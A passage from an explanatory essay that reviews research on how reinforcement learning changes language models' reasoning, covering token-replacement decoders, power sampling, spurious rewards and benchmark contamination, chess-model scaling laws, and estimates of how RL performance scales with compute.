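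5. Both models read the new token, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

One of the problems is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts and never checked for an overlap. With the decoder, 10 attempts succeeded. In one of them, after the text reached the total of 118, the base model's most probable next token would have started a new heading, while the RL model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check for overlap. The RL model chose 84 of the 2,085 tokens in that attempt.

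These are the results for all 120 problems:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | Share of RL's pass@1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35% |
| The same, plus the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51% |
| Replacement decoder | 18.4 | 43.3 | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100% |

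The decoder took about 4% of its tokens from the RL model and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one pair from the Llama family.

All 1,920 of the decoder's answers began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with this word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Formatting may explain part of this recovery. In 43% of the answers, "Alright" replaced the word "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was about to continue the chat format instead of starting on the problem. The 35% figure is also uncertain, because it represents only 3.2 points and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs.

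The later replacements added another 5.2 points. At each of these positions, the decoder both stopped sampling at random and used the RL model's token. Using the base model's own top token there added only 1.5 points, so the other 3.7 depended on using the RL model's token instead.

The effect of "Wait" depended on where it appeared. The RL model wrote it about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" wherever it would have started a new heading after a formula, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong. This supports the earlier evidence that a rise in reflective words doesn't by itself explain RL's gains.

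### Why a few tokens can be a large change

RL could have taught the model a lot despite the 4%. A club chess player would win far more games if a grandmaster took over for one move in 25 and chose when. The club player would still make 96% of the moves, but nobody would conclude that the two were almost equally good. In the decoder, the RL model also reads everything and in effect decides when to step in.

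Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens, but the decoder's averaged 6,217, almost as many as the RL model's 6,504. With 4% of its tokens borrowed, a typical decoder answer contains about 250 of them. Many of these probably make no difference to the result. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and found that about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps". Nobody has yet worked out which of the others were necessary.

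A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities could usually identify the positions where RL had changed the predictions most. It ranked such a position above an ordinary one 97 to 98% of the time. But resampling from the base model at those positions did not raise accuracy, so the improvement depended on the tokens the RL model produced there.

The base model still has to make use of that choice. In an answer about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the decoder's text assumed that the diagonals lay along the axes, and the RL model then supplied "Wait". A correct objection to this assumption followed, but the rest of the answer still used the assumption and reached a wrong result. The RL model also failed this problem in all 16 of its own attempts.

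With 256 attempts per problem, the decoder solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. The base model had caught up with the RL model, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but the RL model's choices still helped within more varied answers. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model gave 15.6 different openings on average, the decoder 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. Taking 92% of whole answers from the RL model and the rest from the base model solved only 61.5% of the problems.

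An RL model that loses its lead at large k may therefore have both learned useful choices and lost variety. The comparison does not show that RL made new solutions possible, because the decoder's lead over the base model could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points). The decoder also runs two models for every token, so it needs more compute for the same number of attempts.

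### Sharpening without training

If RL only makes a model favour answers it already considers probable, there should be a way to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by sampling whole answers in proportion to

p(x)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability of writing answer x, and α is greater than 1. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

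Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make sampling less random, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. In a small example adapted from the paper's, a model begins with A 40% of the time and always continues the same way. It begins with B 60% of the time and then picks one of three equally likely continuations, so each complete B answer has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, power sampling favours A, because the A answer gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the three B answers together get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 favours B, because it squares the probabilities of the opening tokens, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. Power sampling therefore takes into account how likely the continuations are when choosing the first token, which should help when a likely first token has no good continuation.

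Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version x′ in place of x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. After ten such attempts, it adds another block. The method needs no checker, and on MATH500 it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

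On MATH500, the new method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reached 57.3% and GRPO reached 53.7%, although the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Ordinary low-temperature sampling had already reached 69.0% on MATH500, so most of the gain there was possible without the new method. The MATH500 results still support the selection view. The GRPO model's answers were also concentrated among those to which the base model assigned the highest probability.

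The method failed on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues used it with the same α and ten rewrites per block, but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens rather than Karan and Du's 3,072. On the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most probable token and 22.9% for the RL model. The share of its AIME answers with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

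This is evidence against the idea that RL only sharpens all of a model's preferences equally. It isn't conclusive, because ten rewrites per block may have been too few for long answers. Karan and Du acknowledge that the number needed for an accurate sample can grow exponentially with length. RL could also sharpen some preferences more than others, as found in a controlled study of chess models described in the next section.

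### Knowing when to use a reasoning step

Byrnes's main evidence from inside models comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the base model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) that would make the model take that kind of step.

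They then let the base model write answers, intervening whenever the two models disagreed about the next token. At those points, a classifier used the reasoning model's activity to decide which kind of step was due. The program added the matching direction to the base model's activity, and the base model wrote the token. This experiment therefore uses the reasoning model to decide when to intervene and which direction to add, whereas the replacement decoder inserts the reasoning model's own tokens.

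For four models trained by RL alone, this recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model, with help on about 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by SFT, it recovered only 11%. Choosing the kind of step at random, tested on two of the RL models, reduced recovery to 20 to 28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

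The 76% average combines results that differ between benchmarks. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-weight base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5% with help, almost matching the RL model's 97.2%. On MATH500, it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, but the RL model reached 95.8%. For the two larger RL models, the method recovered only about 50 to 60% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks. The unrecovered part might be new ability, or the method might not capture everything. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about their low figure for the distilled models.

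Learning when to take a step may also be a substantial achievement. To know when to check a total, a model has to detect that the total might be wrong, and the failure of fixed rules for "Wait" shows that this is hard to imitate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL may improve a model's ability to detect errors in its reasoning. If so, RL supplied some of the judgement needed to make good use of the steps learned in pretraining.

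### Most weights barely move

RL also leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights the same (86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero), whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% the same. When they repeated two RL training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got models nearly identical to the originals.

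DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so the 14% that changed in R1-Zero still amount to about 94 billion. In the models examined, the changes were also spread over nearly every part and had almost the highest possible rank, which is the measure of capacity that LoRA restricts. Ordinary RL therefore doesn't produce a low-rank change, though one may be enough to get the same accuracy, as Schulman and colleagues found.

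Weights count as "the same" here if they differ by no more than 0.00001, and the number format used rounds heavily. Around 0.01, for example, it can store only values about 0.00006 apart. Many weights may therefore have changed by amounts too small to be stored.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write, not to the reward. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Training on likely text explains why RL disturbs a model less than ordinary SFT does. But the number of changed weights doesn't measure how much the model learned, since changing a few weights can redirect an answer, just as changing a few tokens can.

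### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen models random rewards during RL, and the models' mathematics scores still rose. Other model families gained little or nothing. The Qwen result seems to imply that RL teaches models nothing new.

A random reward cannot favour right answers. If the reward R is independent of the rollout y, the RL update term (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | q) averages to zero, so any consistent improvement must come from somewhere else. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the cap on how far each update can move a token's probability. With random rewards, capped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

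Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems from a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text word for word and answered 2% correctly.

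Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, past the base model's measured limit. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers. Part of its apparent gain on MATH500 also came from adapting to the chat format, since the base model scored much better without it.

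*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing a switch from reasoning to memorised answers inside the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, but Qwen may still have seen the test problems. Both explanations could be right, since a model with less varied output may also recall memorised answers more reliably.

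A rise in a Qwen model's score on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence that RL taught it to reason, unless researchers also test random rewards or use new problems. The leak also weakens evidence for the selection view, because a base model that solves an old problem within 256 attempts may have remembered the answer rather than worked it out. Karan and Du's best-known results also come from Qwen models on MATH500. On AIME, the leak varies by year. Given 60% of each problem's text, the same Qwen model completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none from 2025. The replacement decoder used a newer Qwen model and recovered at least 85% of RL's gain in each of the four AIME years, so recall of old problems is unlikely to explain its success.

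### Answers that do not depend on the written reasoning

Comparing texts can also miss what RL changes, because a model may not use the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the model already favours its final answer after a few words, the rest of the chain has little influence on that answer.

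Researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model by RL on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. Accuracy improved, but on 19 of them the chain of thought had less influence on the answer after training than before. Where the chain of thought ended up with little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so RL had improved something that the written reasoning did not show.

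This weakens Byrnes's inference from readable chains of thought, since the text can stay readable while the model learns to find the answer without using it. But the model was small, and many of the puzzles may be easy enough to solve without written steps. The text clearly matters on AIME problems, where changing about 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the base model's accuracy.

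## Experiments that control both pretraining and RL

Companies pretrained most of the models in the experiments so far, and they rarely publish the text they used. When a model starts using a method after RL, outsiders can't tell whether the pretraining text already contained hundreds of worked examples of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen could recite test problems, but that kind of check misses anything a model has learned without memorising it word for word. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) names this lack of control over pretraining as a central reason why nobody has settled whether RL extends a model's reasoning.

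Ettinger and colleagues document every stage of the open model Olmo 3, but measuring what one kind of text contributed would still require pretraining the model again without it, which few outsiders can afford. Researchers therefore either invent tasks that no pretraining text can contain or train small models from scratch.

### Composing invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform a string of letters. They define a skill as the ability to work out what one function does to a given string. For example, if one function reverses the string and another doubles its first letter, applying both in that order turns "cat" into "tac" and then "ttac". The model learned the single functions before RL. After RL on problems that combined two functions, it could solve combinations it had not practised and improved on longer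 ones. The team's data, shared on Hugging Face, include 500,000 training problems with two functions and test problems with eight.

RL on string functions also made the model better at combining operations in a different task, where it had learned the basic operations but had never had RL on combinations of them. Greater accuracy at each step can't easily explain this, because practice with string functions shouldn't help with unrelated operations. The model seems to have learned something general about working through nested steps. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these improvements.

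Even so, the experiment doesn't prove that RL taught the language model composition from scratch. The functions were new, but the model had already been pretrained on ordinary text, which contains many nested procedures, such as recipes and computer programs. RL may have strengthened a weak ability that the model already had.

An experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) supports this suspicion. Its problems chain together small calculations in a number system that wraps round like a clock. In each part, the model either evaluates a function or works backwards from its value, then uses the result in the next part. When the SFT examples included two-part chains, RL on chains of three to five parts brought large gains. Without those examples, RL brought no gain, although the model could do the separate parts. GRPO would produce this result if the model never completed a chain. The researchers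 conclude that, in their setting, RL can extend composition but can't start it, and they note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Training a model on skills separately seems to be a poor way to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers used RL to train models on two mathematical skills, with no training problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but almost always failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills helped less with combined tasks.

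These findings seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models learned to solve longer problems after RL on single operations alone. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' longer problems were chains of the practised operations, so success depended mostly on accuracy at each step. *OMEGA*'s problems required a model to find a way to combine two different methods.

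How hard a combination is to learn depends on its shape as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. After RL, their models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and could build expressions with new shapes. The models learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before deeply nested ones. They stayed weaker at expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as 3 × (9 − (5 + 2)), than at others of the same depth. Perhaps this is because a model writes from left to right and has to choose the 3 before it has worked out the rest.

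### Between too easy and impossible

Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled the pretraining too. They built reasoning problems out of basic operations, decided how often each kind of problem appeared at each stage of training, and used step-by-step solutions that a program could check. They found that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's competence, meaning hard but still within reach.

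The arithmetic of long solutions shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model gets each operation right 95% of the time:

| Operations needed | Success in one attempt | pass@128 | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | about 100% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 53% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1 in 5 million | about 0% | about 0% |

On the 10-step problems, RL can raise pass@1, but pass@128 has no room to improve. On the 300-step problems, the model almost never earns a reward. Only the 100-step problems offer both some reward and room to improve pass@128, and a developer might still need many rollouts to find the successes.

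This account could reconcile several results from public models. If Yue and colleagues' base models were trained on a lot of competition mathematics, their pass@k was already close to its limit, and RL could only make success more frequent. ProRL did relatively better on generated puzzles, which were probably less common in its starting model's training data.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether a model could apply the same reasoning to problems with a different setting or wording. After RL, the model could do this reliably, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of the new setting. When they held total compute fixed, using some of it for mid-training gave clearly better results than using it all for RL.

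They also claim that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers reduces shortcuts and makes the reasoning sounder. A *Reproduction logbook* from a 2026 challenge for AI agents, which used the paper's released data and models, confirmed five of its claims but disputed this one. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, rewarding steps cut the rate of shortcuts from 46% to 38% in one version and 25% in another, but pass@128 fell from 42.8% to 3.1% and 0.7%, respectively. This automated check is weaker evidence than independently repeating the training would be, but a drop that large needs an explanation.

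According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that, at the edge of a model's ability, RL failed outright on some problems and on others produced "grokking", a sudden jump in performance after a long period without visible progress. Such a jump is plausible when only complete solutions earn a reward, because the first rare successes make further successes more likely. The possibility of a late jump makes negative results harder to interpret, since a researcher who stops a run early may mistake a long plateau for a permanent limit.

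### Chess from pretraining to RL

Shen and colleagues controlled every stage by training chess models from scratch. They wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The full dataset contains 54 billion tokens. The researchers removed every game containing a position from their puzzles, so that the later tests would use positions the models had not seen in pretraining.

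SFT then taught the models to write out a search before moving. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million weights proposed several ways the game might continue, and a program arranged these as a tree. The model being trained learned to write out the branches one after another and then choose the best one. Its chain of thought therefore consists entirely of chess moves.

For RL, Shen and colleagues used GRPO to train the models on puzzles with one correct line of play, while the environment supplied the opponent's replies. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move in the line. Shen and colleagues ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights, starting from different points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They tested the resulting models on 1,480 new puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

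### A law for both stages

The researchers summarised these runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, measured on two levels of intermediate difficulty. C is the compute used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. When C equals C₀, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score a model reaches with the reference amount of RL.

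That score depends on L, the model's loss on human games that it had not seen in pretraining. The fitted curve is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 L)

A pretraining loss of 0.55 on human moves corresponds to a puzzle score of 14% after RL, and a loss of 0.50 corresponds to 24%. Slightly better prediction of human moves in pretraining therefore goes with a much higher puzzle score after RL.

The other function, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with T, the number of pretraining tokens, and more weakly with N, the number of weights:

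g(N, T) = a + b · log₁₀ T + c · log₁₀ N

Shen and colleagues refitted this part four times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these fits, a tenfold increase in pretraining text added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

According to this law, RL widens the gap between models, because the better-pretrained model scores higher at the reference amount of RL and also improves faster. This is consistent with the data, in which the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL was −0.93 at a low amount of RL compute and −0.99 at a high one. A correlation of −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scored higher.

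The formula can't hold indefinitely, because a straight line would eventually pass 100%. It approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve that earlier researchers had fitted to RL on a single model. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already close to their maximum, so their measured gains were misleadingly small. Only the 20-million-weight runs were long enough to estimate where the curve levels off. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss.

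The law predicts well within the tested range. When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error for that size rose to about 5 points. Predictions for much larger models would be even less reliable.

### How to divide the compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and begin RL. In the chess runs, small budgets produced better results when most of the compute went to pretraining, because RL from a weak starting point gained too little to make up for the missing pretraining. Larger budgets favored giving RL a larger share. For the 20-million-weight model, RL's share of compute in the best split rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

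The researchers then used their law to predict the results of training plans they had not run, covering 13 model sizes, 260 budgets and about 400 ways to divide each budget. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-weight model first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-weight model did. A 20% share implies that a tenfold increase in pretraining would add four times as many points as a tenfold increase in RL, as in the earlier example with 20 and 5 points. A 28% share implies that it would add about 2.6 times as many.

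The trend matters more than the exact figures. Many splits near the best one would give almost the same score, but the whole range of good splits moves towards RL as budgets grow. Shen and colleagues also measured compute in arithmetic operations rather than hours. Generating rollouts is slow, so RL's share of machine time would probably be larger than its share of operations.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL is different when the measure is pass@16. For the 20-million-weight model, pass@16 rose sharply early in RL and then more slowly. For larger models, it barely changed and sometimes fell during RL, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more. So the best share for RL depends partly on whether a developer wants the model to succeed on the first attempt or at least once in several.

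### What RL did to individual moves

Chess has few legal moves in any position, so the researchers could estimate the probability of every move before and after RL. They first tested whether RL raises every move's old probability to some fixed power, as Karan and Du's sampling method does for whole answers. For one 50-million-weight model after 750 steps of RL, the best single power was 1.35, which means RL did sharpen the probabilities on average, but by the researchers' measure this accounted for only 17% of the change. The best power also varied widely between positions.

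Shen and colleagues then tracked the correct move in each position. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three before RL, and RL made it more likely. On harder puzzles, it was more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three. It was also more common for the correct move to stay outside the top three while RL strengthened the wrong move that the model had already preferred.

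In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the right one remained unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the right move became the most likely, although another wrong move also kept substantial probability.

These results partly support both views. RL made some moves likely that the model had almost never chosen, so it did more than strengthen the moves the model already preferred. But RL can still learn from a move that the model rarely makes. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 28% of groups of eight rollouts. A puzzle that needs three such moves, however, could look impossible before RL even though the model could already make each one, as in Byrnes's account of long solutions.

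The reinforced errors help explain why pass@16 hardly improved. When the model already favours a wrong move and RL makes that move more likely, 16 attempts are less likely to include the right one, and this can cancel the gains on other puzzles.

The written searches also came to include more alternatives and better moves, but they hardly got deeper. Even after 1,000 steps, the 50-million-weight model's searches seldom contained four correct moves in a row. RL therefore improved the model's suggestions and its choice among them more than its ability to plan far ahead.

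### RL before pretraining has finished

The chess models did poorly when RL began too soon. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) examined how early in pretraining RL can work. They pretrained a 1-billion-weight language model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies during pretraining. They started separate runs of RL, SFT, and SFT followed by RL from each copy, and continued each run until it stopped improving.

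RL already helped the copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, raising its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. This copy had seen only a fifth of the tokens recommended by Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb that calls for about 20 tokens per weight. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone, which used no written solutions, matched SFT followed by RL.

These early results depended on the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve while others that differed only in seed improved, and the reported gains come from the runs that worked. SFT followed by RL also kept a clear lead over RL alone on the harder MATH problems.

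Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. When they pretrained a model with 4 billion weights on the same text, it scored higher, but RL improved its scores no more than it had improved the original model's. When they kept the original size and added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining, RL improved scores much more. The chess law can't show this effect because the models used to derive it were all trained on the same kind of games and differed only in size and amount of pretraining data.

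They also claim that RL sharpens a model's answers only if it follows SFT. Applying RL directly to a pretrained copy raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they used SFT first, it raised pass@32, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so it had little left to discover during RL.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook versions trained by RL without SFT. Two differences may account for the conflict. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts, and the base models often took the lead only after more than 32. Their base models had also finished pretraining, whereas a copy saved early in pretraining still has much to learn about school mathematics. Bansal and colleagues' result therefore fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's condition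 that pretraining must leave room for improvement.

This finding is also compatible with the chess results, because early RL can work well without being the best use of limited compute. Bansal and colleagues measured whether it works when every run gets as much compute as it needs, while Shen and colleagues measured whether it is the best use of a limited budget.

Since SFT and RL seemed to have different strengths, Bansal and colleagues combined them by averaging an update from each at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one written solution per problem, but with some loss in pass@1.

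### An analytical model with the opposite trend

Small experiments still take a lot of compute, so *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with networks simple enough to describe by equations. (Patel here is Nishil Patel of University College London, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) In its version of pretraining, a network learns from unlabelled data which features carry information. A second network then uses those features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions.

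SFT corrects this second network after every decision, but some of the corrections are wrong. RL's rewards are reliable, but the network earns one only if every decision is right. With 12 decisions and pure guessing, that happens once in 4,096 attempts. At 80% accuracy per decision, it happens in 7% of attempts. The network therefore learns almost nothing from RL at first and then improves quickly, much like the sudden learning that Sun and colleagues observed. Starting with SFT shortens this slow phase because it makes each decision more accurate. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a 1-billion-weight language model on GSM8K.

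Partial credit also shortens the wait. If the network earns a reward for getting at least 8 of 10 decisions right, its accuracy at first rises 36 times as fast as when all 10 must be right. But later progress is slower, because attempts with mistakes keep earning rewards.

In Patel and colleagues' model, neither SFT nor RL can recover useful information that pretraining missed. The lowest possible error falls only with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving it takes four times as much data. This limit on the later stages partly follows from the design, because the pretrained features stay fixed during SFT and RL. The model therefore can't be used to test whether RL creates new features.

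Patel and colleagues then searched for the best way to divide compute among the three stages. Pretraining always took the largest share. When one in five corrections was wrong, the best share for RL first rose and then fell as the budget grew, whereas in the chess experiments it rose throughout. The fall probably comes from SFT, because in the analytical model longer SFT lets the RL that follows reach a higher final accuracy, so a larger budget can make more SFT worthwhile. Shen and colleagues used the same SFT recipe for every chess model, so any extra compute had to go to pretraining or RL. When the corrections in the SFT data were perfect, Patel and colleagues' best plan relied on SFT, and more errors shifted compute towards RL.

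### From small experiments to large language models

Some of the findings hold in more realistic settings. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their chess study with a 1-billion-weight language model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. They took 14 copies from different points in pretraining and gave each the same SFT, then RL on mathematics problems. A lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and copies that had read more text improved faster during RL. Because they used only one model size, they could not check the effect of size or the best division of compute.

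Composition has passed a test on larger models. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. They trained models on pairs and tested them on chains of three:

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy after ordinary RL | Accuracy after RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
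| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The result supports the claim that practice on short combinations helps with longer ones. But because these models had been through ordinary pretraining, it can't show where the ability to combine came from.

The numbers from the toy settings are much less likely to carry over. Shen and colleagues warn against using their figures to predict results for language models. Chess needs no knowledge of the world and no fluent writing, a program can check every move exactly, and each of the puzzles has a single solution. The best RL share, 28% for chess, could be quite different for a model that also has to know history and write clearly. Bansal and colleagues' pretraining mix contained more mathematics than ordinary web text does, which probably let RL on mathematics work earlier.

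Leading developers also use RL for much longer tasks. Shen et al. and Bansal et al. limited responses in the chess and mathematics runs to between about 2,000 and 3,600 tokens, while Ord guessed that long tasks with tools take a million tokens per rollout. At that length, rewards would be rarer and each would take far more compute to obtain, which could change both the best time to begin RL and the share of compute it should get.

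## How performance grows with RL compute

In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant number of points. OpenAI had published the same pattern for a large language model in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rises with RL compute in the first chart and with inference compute in the second. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, and it grows with the length of the model's chain of thought. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. OpenAI left the numbers off both axes.

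A developer can also spend inference compute on more attempts. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

### Ord's reading of the slopes

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) used two charts to compare how much RL compute and inference compute had improved o1. He judged that compute increased by a factor of about 100 across each chart, and confirmed this in a revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from a copy of the charts with numbers on the axes. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

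As in the chess law, the slope of each line is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The slope is about 30 for inference and about 16.5 for RL, which Ord treats as half. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases, so the multiple of compute has to be squared. A developer needs 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Ten times as much RL compute gives the same gain as only about three times as much inference compute (√10 ≈ 3.2).

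These are round numbers. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute. Ord checks his estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, in which accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. At that rate, the same 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much. On either estimate, RL compute must grow by a factor of thousands to produce the gain that a hundredfold increase in inference compute produces.

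Ord also compares finished models. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on sets of software problems and science questions. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but he infers that increase from the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison can't test the rule. Improvements other than RL may also have saved tokens, in which case these comparisons overstate the effect of RL.

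Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord cites two earlier estimates, one from experiments with board games, that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. He squares 1,000 to estimate that RL compute must grow 1,000,000-fold to match one GPT generation. Ord calls this an educated guess, and squaring magnifies any error. If the right figure for inference were 300, the figure for RL would be 90,000.

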